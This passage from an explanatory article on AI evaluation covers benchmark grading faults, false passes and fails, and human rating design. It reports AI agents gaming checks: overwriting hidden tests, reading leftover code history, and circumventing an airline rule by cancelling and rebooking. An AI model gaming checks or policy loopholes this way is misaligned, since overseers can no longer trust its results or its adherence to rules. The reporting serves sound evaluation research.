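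A checker of this sort also does not test whether the reply makes sense, so 400 words of gibberish would satisfy "write at least 400 words". *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, still uses strict and loose scoring but gives zero to any reply that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language. A program can detect the wrong language fairly easily, but detecting incoherence usually takes a reader or another model.

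Models have since become much better at IFEval's instructions, and newer tests use harder or different ones. *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to function calling, where a model operates tools such as a calendar. It drops instruction types that models already passed 90 to 100 per cent of the time, such as writing everything in capitals. IFBench, which has 300 prompts and its own strict checker, is useful for testing whether a skill carries over to unfamiliar instructions. *DIAL* (2026) uses it this way because the training method it tests uses IFEval's instruction types, so a model could do well on IFEval without having learned anything more general.

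### Requests with many right answers

If a user asks for any half hour when two people are free, the test's author can either narrow the request until only one answer is right or write a separate test for each condition.

Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *NATURAL PLAN*, take the first approach in 1,000 calendar problems. One of them asks for a half-hour meeting between Gerald and Melissa on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00:

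| | Busy | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Gerald | 10:30–11:00, 12:00–14:00, 14:30–15:00 | 9:00–10:30, 11:00–12:00, 14:00–14:30, 15:00–17:00 |
| Melissa | 9:00–9:30, 10:00–11:00, 12:30–16:00 | 9:30–10:00, 11:00–12:30, 16:00–17:00 |
| Both | | 9:30–10:00, 11:00–12:00, 16:00–17:00 |

If meetings start on the hour or half hour, the group could meet at 9:30, 11:00, 11:30, 16:00 or 16:30. The problem also specifies the earliest available time, which leaves only 9:30. A program extracts the day and times from the model's answer and passes the answer if these are identical to the stored solution. The prompt includes five solved examples so that models will answer in a form the program can read.

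This approach depends on the sentence about the earliest time. The paper's appendix prints a similar problem about Harold, who is free all day, and Patrick, who is busy for much of it. They could meet for half an hour at 9:30, 10:00, 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 or 16:30. The printed version leaves out that sentence, yet the only solution given is 9:30. The omission may be a printing error, but if a model received the problem in that form and answered 10:00, the program would mark a correct answer as wrong.

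Yao and colleagues put more work into ruling this out for τ-bench. If a simulated customer has no preferred way to pay, for example, it may give different answers in different trials, and the final database will differ too. They therefore wrote an instruction for the customer, ran an agent, read the record of the conversation and revised the instruction, repeating this until they found no ambiguity. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never passed, since a very low pass rate can result from a wrong expected answer as well as from a hard task.

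*BENCHAGENTS* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach in BA-CALENDAR, a set of 2,000 scheduling problems. A separate program tests each condition, such as the meeting's length, everyone's availability, the gaps before and after it, and any hours to avoid. For Gerald and Melissa, the tests would be whether the proposed meeting lasts 30 minutes, falls between 9:00 and 17:00, and takes place when both are free. A meeting at 11:15 passes all of these tests, although nobody listed it as an answer. If the group wants the earliest time, a program can also check that no earlier slot passes the other tests.

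With separate tests, the author can report both the fraction of conditions that an answer met and whether it met all of them. The fraction can be a misleading measure of success. A proposal for 13:00 has the right length and falls within office hours, so it would earn half marks even though neither Gerald nor Melissa can attend. Most of the seven models that Butt and colleagues tested scored nearly 50 per cent lower when an answer had to meet every condition. The fraction is more useful for diagnosis, because it can show, for instance, that a model handles lengths well but often overlooks the gap between meetings.

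Storing one answer tends to cause false fails, because the author can overlook another right answer. If the author writes separate tests instead, the more likely error is a false pass caused by a forgotten condition. Separate tests are usually the better choice for a scheduling assistant, because the conditions are few and easy to list, and the request can leave the exact time vague, as real requests often do.

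### Comparing a model with itself

A tester can sometimes find errors without knowing the right answer, by asking for the same thing in different words. If "Book Priya for Thursday at 3:30 pm" and "Put Priya in my diary for half past three on Thursday afternoon" lead to entries at different times, at least one entry is wrong, and a program can detect this by comparing them. The program could also compare entries for differently worded versions of "Thursday afternoon, not too late", but several times would be acceptable, so a difference would show inconsistency and not necessarily an error. An assistant that always books 13:30 would pass this test, so it has to supplement a check of the time itself.

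The approach goes back to CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues published in 2020. They changed the wording of inputs in controlled ways while keeping the meaning the same, and found that language software failed systematically. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) applies the idea to large scheduling problems, such as assigning jobs to machines, nurses to shifts and courses to rooms. It has 1,132 problems, and a program checks each schedule against every hard constraint (a condition that a valid schedule must meet).

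To measure the effect of wording, they used fixed templates to write 470 of the problems in several forms without changing the underlying problem. One form was plain, and the others reordered the constraints, moved the problem to a different setting such as film production, paraphrased the sentences, or combined all these changes. They then compared a model's violation rate (the number of broken constraints per assignment in its schedule) on the plain form with its rate on each of the others. They measured the size of each change but not its direction, because improvements on some problems could otherwise cancel out declines on others.

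The violation rate would change somewhat anyway, so Sharma and Sharma also estimated a noise level. They took 150 problems, produced three random versions of each kind of rewording, such as three different orders of the constraints, and measured how much the violation rate varied among them. They counted an effect only if it was clearly larger than this noise level.

Reordering the constraints had an effect beyond the noise for five of the 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The effects of paraphrasing and changing the setting mostly stayed within the noise, but that doesn't show that the models ignore such changes. A model that reacts strongly to every new setting would also vary from one new setting to another, which would raise its noise level. Sharma and Sharma acknowledge this limit.

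The results for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, depend heavily on the measure. Reordering the constraints left its median violation rate at zero, but when all the changes were applied together, the share of problems for which it produced a valid schedule fell from 84.0 to 61.5 per cent. A single broken constraint makes a schedule invalid, and the median can stay at zero even when a large minority of schedules are invalid. These problems average between 30 and 740 constraints, depending on the type, which is far more than a request about one meeting contains, so wording should affect an ordinary scheduling assistant less than it affected the models here.

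In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the prompts of IFEval more freely. Each of their 541 test cases has ten related prompts, some reworded, some with an extra instruction, and some with a different number or task. A model passes a case only if it passes all ten. GPT-5 scored 95.9 per cent on the original test and about 78 per cent on the new one, a relative drop of 18.3 per cent.

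Part of that fall comes from requiring ten passes. A model with an independent 95.9 per cent chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 0.959<sup>10</sup> ≈ 66 per cent of the time. GPT-5 did better, which suggests that its failures cluster in certain test cases. Dong and colleagues found more direct evidence of sensitivity in a pilot experiment that varied only the requested number of words. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fail many cases.

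### Testing the check itself

A check is a program, and its author should test it before using it to grade a model. The first test is a reference solution, an example of correct behaviour that has to pass. Anthropic recommends making one for every task, because it proves that the task is possible and that the graders work. In Priya's case, a short script can create the entry at 15:30, send one invitation and return a suitable reply. It also helps to try several correct solutions that differ in details the user left open, such as the meeting's title or the format of the time in the reply.

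The author should then try agents that don't deserve to pass. The easiest to write is one that does nothing. The full check fails this agent because no new entry appears in the calendar. But if a user asks the assistant to cancel all meetings on a day that has none, the correct final state is the starting state, so an agent that does nothing passes. In WorkBench, 18 per cent of tasks require no action. τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks. The author can reduce this problem by also requiring a reply that explains why nothing changed.

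Another useful agent lists every possible answer. If it replies with every half hour from 9:00 to 16:30, a search of the reply for "3:30 pm" or its equivalents will succeed. If it books Priya into every half hour, a program that looks for any entry at 15:30 will pass it too. The full check allows only one new entry, so it catches the extra bookings, but it doesn't catch a correct booking followed by a reply that lists every time of day. The author could allow the reply to mention only the start and end of the meeting, but the check would then fail a helpful reply such as "Priya is booked for 3:30 pm, and your 4:30 call still stands".

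Random guessing gives a baseline for the scores. There are 16 half-hour slots between 9:00 and 17:00, and five of them suit Gerald and Melissa, so a random choice passes 31 per cent of the time. A model that scores 35 per cent on problems like this is little better than guessing. If only the earliest suitable slot counts, a random choice passes 6 per cent of the time.

The test set also needs cases where the assistant should not book. Priya might already have a meeting at 15:30 when the assistant's instructions tell it to ask before double-booking, or the user's calendar might already contain the meeting with her, so that booking it again would create a duplicate. BA-CALENDAR includes problems with no possible slot, where the right answer is "No common time slot available". Most of the models tested, all from 2024, recognised fewer than 40 per cent of these problems. OpenAI's o1-preview recognised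 about 70 per cent, but it was also among the models most likely to say that no slot existed when there was one, so its score on the impossible problems alone would overstate its ability.

Tests that reward only caution have the opposite weakness, because an agent can pass them by being too cautious. On SABENCH's ambiguous tasks, models changed something before asking in 38.8 per cent of runs, although they had been instructed to ask. An agent that asked about everything would have scored perfectly on that measure but been frustrating to use. *Task Success Is Not Enough* therefore also reports how often agents ask for clarification needlessly.

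When Anthropic developed web search for its Claude assistant, it learned to test both whether the model searches when it should and whether it avoids searching when it shouldn't. Testing only the first may lead to a model that searches for almost everything. The team therefore included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that the model should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the instructions and the evaluation.

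A check's author can balance the cases for a booking assistant by using the same request with two calendars. In one, Priya is free at 15:30 and the assistant should book. In the other, she is busy and it should ask. An assistant that always books passes half of these cases, and so does one that always asks. Each scores zero if the author gives credit only when an assistant handles both calendars correctly.

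## How often are pass-or-fail checks wrong, and in which direction?

The faults in the early versions of the meeting check also occur in published benchmarks, including some that AI companies cite when they launch new models. The share of tasks in which auditors have found faults ranges from about one in twenty to nearly half, depending on the benchmark. The errors include both false passes and false fails, and which kind auditors report depends partly on their method. They find false passes when they try to trick a check, and false fails when they read through a strong model's failures.

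### False passes

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks for agents. Seven had faults in how they graded outcomes, and seven had faults in the tasks themselves, such as a shortcut that let an agent pass without having the skill the task was meant to test. The ten were not a random sample, so these counts are weak evidence about benchmarks in general. The individual cases are more informative because the team measured how much each fault could change a score.

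An agent that does nothing passed 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks, because those tasks called for a refusal, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35 per cent. The agent that does nothing also passed 6 per cent of the retail tasks. A second trivial agent, which replies with the entire contents of the database, passed 40 per cent of the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of the retail tasks. It passes the extra tasks because their checks look for a piece of text from the database.

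The 38 per cent is the score of a useless agent, not the rate of false passes among useful ones. An agent that looks up the ticket, reads the airline's rules and refuses the request will pass the same tasks, and those passes are correct. The fault therefore inflates the scores of weak agents most.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that compares agents under standard conditions, has since removed faulty tasks from the airline set. Its page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, and *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the other 26. The faults include wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the airline's policy, ambiguous descriptions, and dates in the past that make the requested action impossible. Removing these tasks makes the test fairer, but a silent agent can still pass a well-written task that calls for a refusal.

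WebArena tests agents on copies of real websites, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that its faults inflate scores by 1.4 to 5.2 per cent. Some of its checks search the answer for a phrase and ignore everything else, so an agent can pass by including a lot of irrelevant text. On tasks that have no answer, a model judge accepts an empty reply. For a journey on foot and by car, the judge also accepted times of 45 and 8 minutes, which add up to 53, although the answer key gave a total of 63. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on WebArena, it replaced the old judge, GPT-4, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rewrote the judge's instructions. The new judge may well be more accurate, but its scores aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

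KernelBench provides better evidence of how false passes affect real scores. It asks models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and compares each kernel's output with that of a reference program on random inputs. The check varied the numbers in those inputs but not their shape or arrangement in memory, so a kernel that worked for only one arrangement could pass. Some of the functions also hardly depended on the input. For example, max(0, *x* − 2) is zero for every *x* up to 2, so a kernel that always returns zero looks correct on small inputs.

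Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write tests that would expose them. They verified these tests by hand, then ran them on all the kernels from an earlier project. The original check had overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. The kernels all came from one project, so the error in other models' scores may be larger or smaller.

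Even a small rate of false passes can change a ranking. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on bugs in open-source software, and grades each fix by running tests that the model can't see. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass about 5 per cent of these tasks with an incorrect fix. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values, but the test only used data in which both variables were missing from the same rows. One agent's fix removed the missing values from each variable separately and stopped with an error if the two lists then had different lengths. It passed, although it would fail on any data with a missing value in only one variable. False passes like this put 24 per cent of the top 50 places on the leaderboard in the wrong order, because many of the systems have very similar scores.

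### False fails

In CORE-Bench, agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent and later 95 per cent, with no change to the model. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 account by the team that ran the test, about two thirds of this rise came from a change in the agent software, which gives a model its tools and runs its steps, rather than from grading. The score rose from 42 to 78 per cent when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, replaced the team's standard agent software with Anthropic's Claude Code. The standard software had apparently held this model back, although an older model, Opus 4.1, did better with it than with Claude Code.

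Corrections to the grading raised the score from 78 to 95 per cent. The team regraded eight tasks by hand and dropped a ninth because its dataset was no longer online. Some of the eight had ambiguous instructions. Others were misgraded because of how the team had set the range of acceptable answers. They had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95 per cent prediction interval, which for three runs is normally the mean plus or minus about five standard deviations. If all three runs give the same number, the standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. This would explain why a grader marked 96.12 wrong when the reference answer was 96.124991….

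The team had not noticed these faults when it built the benchmark, because the best agents then scored only about 20 per cent. Suppose 5 per cent of a benchmark's tasks have a check that nobody can pass. If an agent solves 20 per cent of the other tasks, faulty checks cause only about 6 per cent of its failures, and someone who reads a few of those failures will probably see only mistakes by the agent. If the agent solves 95 per cent of the other tasks, faulty checks cause about half of its failures.

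Reviewing only the failures can also bias a score upwards, since it can only turn fails into passes. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists an automatic score of 77.78 per cent and a regraded score of 95.5 per cent for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, but only automatic scores for the other agents. Comparing the automatic scores is therefore fairer, even though the regraded score is probably closer to what Opus 4.5 can do.

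#### Loopholes and thresholds

The flight-booking task that Opus 4.5 failed by finding a loophole comes from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's policy forbids changes to the cheapest tickets, so the agent passes the check only if it refuses. In some trials, Opus 4.5 got around the rule by cancelling the booking and making a new one, on the grounds that this wasn't a change. In others, it upgraded the customer to a higher class, where changes are allowed, and then changed the flight.

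Anthropic favours the model's solution in its guide to evaluations, but wrote in the model's system card that the solution conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. The fail was false only if the agent's job is to follow the policy's wording rather than its purpose. The model stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic reworded the policy to forbid changing a flight by any means, which suggests that the original wording was much of the problem.

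Anthropic also made a version of the airline test that fixes the loopholes and several other faults, and sent the corrections to the benchmark's creators.

| Model | Original airline test | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

The faults hid a gap of about ten points between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and made Sonnet 4.5 look better than Opus 4.1 when the two were about level. Anthropic corrected a test of its own models, so another group's corrections might give somewhat different numbers. But the comparison shows that faults in a check don't lower every model's score equally.

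Several tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, favoured models that ignored their instructions. Anthropic reports that these tasks asked the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. A model that stopped at the target failed, while one that kept going could pass. METR (2026) has since revised its set of 170 tasks, removing 15 and changing the definitions of another 40. Most of these had confusing descriptions, were easy to game or had scoring errors.

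#### Wrong keys and outdated checks

A check that was correct when written can become wrong later. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, and some of its checks look for particular elements of live web pages. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser, which lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

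Wrong answer keys can cause both kinds of error, because they reject right answers and accept any wrong answer that happens to match. Understanding AI, a newsletter, puts the error rate at around 6.5 per cent for MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam for models, so a score much above 93 per cent is suspicious. In a sample of 500 tasks from BIRD, which tests whether models can turn questions into database queries, 11.65 per cent of the keys were wrong. Zhu and colleagues use this rate, *e*, to estimate a system's true success rate *p* from its measured score *p*<sub>0</sub>:

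*p* = (1 − *e*)*p*<sub>0</sub> + *e*(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)

The first term counts the passes that a correct key produced, and the second adds the fails that a wrong key produced. For the top system, this correction lowers the measured 74.9 per cent to about 69 per cent, plus or minus roughly two points. With that much uncertainty, its true rank could be anywhere from first to thirteenth.

The formula assumes that a wrong key always reverses the correct verdict, so it overestimates the true rates of weak systems. A small, old model that scored 6.3 per cent gets an estimated true rate of about 16 per cent. That estimate implies that the model was right almost every time it was marked wrong because of a wrong key, but it probably got most of those questions wrong. The formula is more useful as a warning against trusting small differences between systems than as a way to correct their scores.

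### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a repaired version of an earlier benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. Less than two years later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious faults in many of those 500.

The audit covered 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they found. The reviewers judged 59.4 per cent of the problems to be faulty. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different function name would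 fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked work that the description didn't include. One problem described a single bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

OpenAI selected problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500, and the true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362 in this round. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, reported in its *SWE-bench Verified*, was well below that, at 5 to 10 per cent. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

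OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that wasn't in the description, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. A test with a hidden requirement therefore fails a model that works only from the description, but can pass one that remembers the original fix.

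OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, and later audited it too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. The reviews found four main kinds of fault.

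| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand details that the instructions don't give | False fail |
| Underspecified instructions | The instructions omit a requirement that the tests enforce and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer | False fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests examine only part of the requested feature | False pass |
| Misleading instructions | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | False fail |

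AI agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken and no longer recommends using it.

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers identified as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the automated review in 4.1 per cent. This may be because a false fail produces an error message to investigate, while a false pass looks like an ordinary success. The engineers' higher count isn't necessarily right, since some of these judgements are debatable. But both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither count includes faults it missed.

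Most of the faults cause false fails, yet the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only about 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Low-coverage tests pass some incomplete fixes, but both reviews found too few of these tests to explain all of those passes. The models must also have met some requirements that the instructions left out or got wrong, either by guessing well or because they had seen the original fix. OpenAI's earlier tests had found some signs that models had seen the original fixes for SWE-Bench Pro, though far fewer than for SWE-bench Verified.

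### Satisfying the check without doing the task

False passes become more common if developers train a model on a faulty check's verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. If the verdict is the only feedback, training rewards a passing shortcut as much as a real solution. Suppose a model completes a hard task in 2 per cent of its attempts and passes by a shortcut in another 10 per cent. Five out of six passing attempts are then shortcuts, so training mostly reinforces the shortcut. The pass rate rises, but the model may not get better at the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it doesn't require any intention to cheat.

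The full meeting check has a gap of this kind because it doesn't test how long the meeting lasts. An assistant that adds a one-minute entry for Priya at 15:30 passes, although few assistants would do this without a reason. If the developer added a rule against overlapping meetings and then trained the assistant on many different calendars, very short entries would pass slightly more often than half-hour ones, and training would gradually favour them. Trying twenty versions of the assistant's instructions and keeping the highest-scoring one would favour them in the same way, but less strongly.

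Some benchmarks have allowed much bigger shortcuts. SWE-Lancer, which tests agents on freelance programming jobs, stored its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent did not need the password to replace the tests with one that always passes, and so could score 100 per cent without doing any of the jobs. They did not show that any model had done this. In some internal tests, however, Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left over from previous trials.

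Developers can also leak answers by accident. In December 2025, the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed all results for one agent because the file of examples given to the agent contained cases from the test.

Testers can block many shortcuts by controlling what the agent can reach. Epoch AI cuts off the network and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a way to catch shortcuts that remain. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change any scores.

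Hiding the tests also helps, and METR's *Research Update* (2025) says that it makes reward hacking much less likely. But it also made the unstated requirements in the two coding benchmarks so damaging, because a model could not discover them. A tester can avoid both problems by stating every requirement in the instructions and hiding only the test inputs. For the meeting assistant, the instructions would say that meetings last half an hour by default, but not which calendars the test will use.

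### Which faults can a better check remove?

Many of these faults are bugs that programmers can fix without changing what the task asks for. Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. One of its checks searched a database log for a command that makes the database pause, and passed the agent if the command appeared, whether or not it had run. This fault alone had raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. KernelBench's check needs more varied inputs, SWE-Lancer's tests need to be out of the agent's reach, and CORE-Bench's range of answers needs to allow for rounding.

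Fixing the known faults doesn't reveal how many are left. SWE-bench Verified was a careful repair of an earlier benchmark, yet later audits still found faults in at least 16 per cent of it. Every paper in CORE-Bench had been checked by hand, but the benchmark did not allow for some of the correct methods that a stronger agent would use. Repairs also make it harder to compare new scores with old ones.

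Other faults come from an incomplete specification, and someone has to decide what the task requires before a programmer can fix the check. In τ²-bench, for example, the policy leaves unclear whether the airline wants its agents to allow cancelling and rebooking. Anthropic could settle this for the test by rewriting the policy, but for a real airline only its managers could settle it. METR's threshold error also came from a mismatch between the instructions and the grader, but to fix it the author only had to choose between "reach" and "exceed".

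The problem is harder to fix in the two coding benchmarks. OpenAI explains that developers wrote the original bug reports for other developers, often during long discussions, and wrote the tests to confirm one particular change. Adding every requirement to the description can make such a task fair, but it also makes the task easier and less realistic, because part of a programmer's job is to find out what the writer of a vague report wants.

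ProgramBench, released by Meta in 2026, gives the agent another way to find the missing requirements. The agent has to rebuild a program from incomplete documentation and a working copy that it can run but not read. It can find out how the program behaves by running the copy. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, four leading agents spent 23 to 34 per cent of their actions doing this. The benchmark includes a test only if the original program passes it and a dummy program fails it. For a booking assistant, the equivalent of the working copy is a simulated user who can answer its questions. The simulated user can only answer questions that the test's author has already settled.

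Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that, because some faults will remain, every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score seems especially useful because it lets readers see whether a model's lead depends on disputed tasks.

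An audit can compare a check only with requirements that somebody has thought of. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it, which suggests that ordinary checks leave out a good deal that matters to people. Whoever wrote the meeting test can easily add a rule about length after seeing a one-minute entry. They have to show people some bookings and ask them to learn what else users would object to, such as an invitation with no title or a meeting booked straight after a long flight.

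## How is a human evaluation built?

A human evaluation requires many of the same decisions as a pass-or-fail check, because someone has to decide what counts as good before grading starts. Suppose the developer of the scheduling assistant has rewritten its instructions and wants to know whether users prefer the new version's replies. Both versions have handled the same 100 requests, and a program has already checked the calendar entries.

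### The question put to raters

"Is this a good reply?" is a poor question, because one rater will judge the tone and another will judge whether the assistant booked the right time. Raters judging the booking also need to see the request and the calendar entry, which the rater who gave the 13:30 booking five out of five did not have. If the developer cares only about wording, a narrower question works better, such as "Which of these messages would you rather receive after making this request?"

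Developers can also ask raters about several qualities separately. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people talk to pairs of unnamed models and compare them on five questions, which covered the overall winner, task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety. A model's rank could depend on the question. Grok 3 came second of 28 models on task performance but eighth on communication style.

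People called a tie in 10 per cent of the overall verdicts, but in 65 per cent of those on trust, ethics and safety. One likely reason is that an ordinary chat about holidays or recipes gives a model few chances to behave unethically. Most meeting requests would likewise give it few chances to mishandle private information, so the developer should ask about privacy only where the user has mentioned something private.

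### Scores, labels or comparisons

Each rating format leaves something out, so the choice depends on what the developer wants to learn.

| Format | Example | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "How clear is this reply, from 1 to 5?" | What a 3 means to this rater |
| Label | "Would you accept this reply, yes or no?" | Any difference between two acceptable replies |
| Pairwise comparison | "Which of these two replies is clearer?" | Whether either reply is good enough |

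Scores are quick to collect, but people use the scale differently. Averaging over several raters helps with this. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people scored how well captions matched their images. Any two of them agreed only moderately, but their average scores correlated at 0.93 with the reference scores. A rater who sees one answer at a time may also miss subtle differences between answers, according to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025).

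A comparison doesn't require raters to share a scale. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, used comparisons on their public voting site because they saw no practical way to get thousands of visitors to follow one grading standard. But if both versions of the assistant book the wrong hour, a comparison will still produce a winner. The site therefore also has a "both are bad" button, which lets voters label both responses as bad instead of choosing between them.

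Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used the "both are bad" button to study how labels and comparisons change over time. They analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same person. But among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

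They attribute the rise to people expecting more as newer models improved. The voting records contain no prompts, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu could control for difficulty only through tags and other summary data, and some of the rise may come from harder questions. Either way, if raters accepted 80 per cent of the old version's replies in January and 80 per cent of the new version's in June, a developer can't conclude that the versions are equally good. Having raters judge some of the January replies again in June, as researchers did with AI-generated research ideas, would reveal any shift in standards. A similar correction, estimated from votes on other models, reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

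### Instructions and a rubric

Raters need written instructions and, if they give scores, a rubric that describes each level. In a rubric for clarity, the developer might assign 5 to a reply that gives the day, time and guest in its first sentence, 3 to one that gives them later, and 1 to one that leaves any out.

A rubric this precise should make raters more consistent, but a program could apply most of it. A looser rubric lets unforeseen objections affect the score, but raters will disagree more. A simple compromise is to add a comment box, where raters can record objections the rubric doesn't cover.

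In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people rated the same 50 pairs of texts. They saw the full task and a checklist of its requirements, then gave each text five scores from 1 to 5 using a shared rubric. They could add comments but could not see each other's scores. In a separate study of 30 pairs, raters chose the better text in each pair, and the researchers analysed these choices and the scores independently. The scheduling developer could likewise use comparisons to choose a version and scores to learn what to fix.

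The developer should also try the instructions on a small batch of replies before collecting the final ratings. If two raters disagree about whether an unrequested agenda makes a reply less clear, the developer can add a sentence to the instructions saying whether it does.

### Choosing the raters

People who use the assistant know best whether its replies annoy them, but they may not notice when it breaks a company rule. Paid crowd workers are easier to recruit in large numbers, but many may never have managed a busy calendar. An experienced executive assistant would spot more scheduling mistakes, but might also object to things an ordinary user would never care about.

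The choice of raters can change the result. Petrova and colleagues recruited raters in the United States and the United Kingdom by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Age shifted the rankings more than ethnicity or politics did. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells this kind of recruitment, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of raters matters. They have released the data for others to check.

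Volunteers cost less, but the developer has little control over who takes part. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government site where anyone can compare two unnamed models without creating an account. Schools and universities use it widely, and science and education make up about 32 per cent of the topics. Termignon and colleagues therefore treat the site's ranking as indicative. A model that explains physics well to teenagers could rank highly there and still be a poor scheduling assistant.

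### Hiding the source and mixing the order

Raters who know which version wrote a reply may favour the one they expect to be better, so the developer should remove version names before showing them the replies. Complete blinding is harder, because raters will soon recognise the new version if, for example, it always offers to add an agenda. Deleting the offers would hide the source, but it would also remove part of what raters are supposed to judge.

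The position of a reply also affects how people vote. Suppose people choose the left-hand reply 55 per cent of the time when two replies are equally good. If the new version always appears on the left, it will seem better even if nothing has changed. The developer should have a program pick the sides at random for each comparison. People will still favour the left, but this will help each version about equally often. Shuffling the order of the requests likewise spreads the effects of tiredness.

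Blinding and random order protect only against favouritism towards a source or a position. They don't remove raters' other biases, such as a preference for long or confident answers.

### Measuring agreement

Several people should rate at least some of the same replies. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether a low score comes from a bad reply or a harsh rater. Suppose two people each label the new version's 100 replies as acceptable or not:

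| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 replies, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But two people who each accepted 80 per cent of the replies at random would have a chance agreement of 0.68, because they would both accept a reply with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both reject it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

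Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

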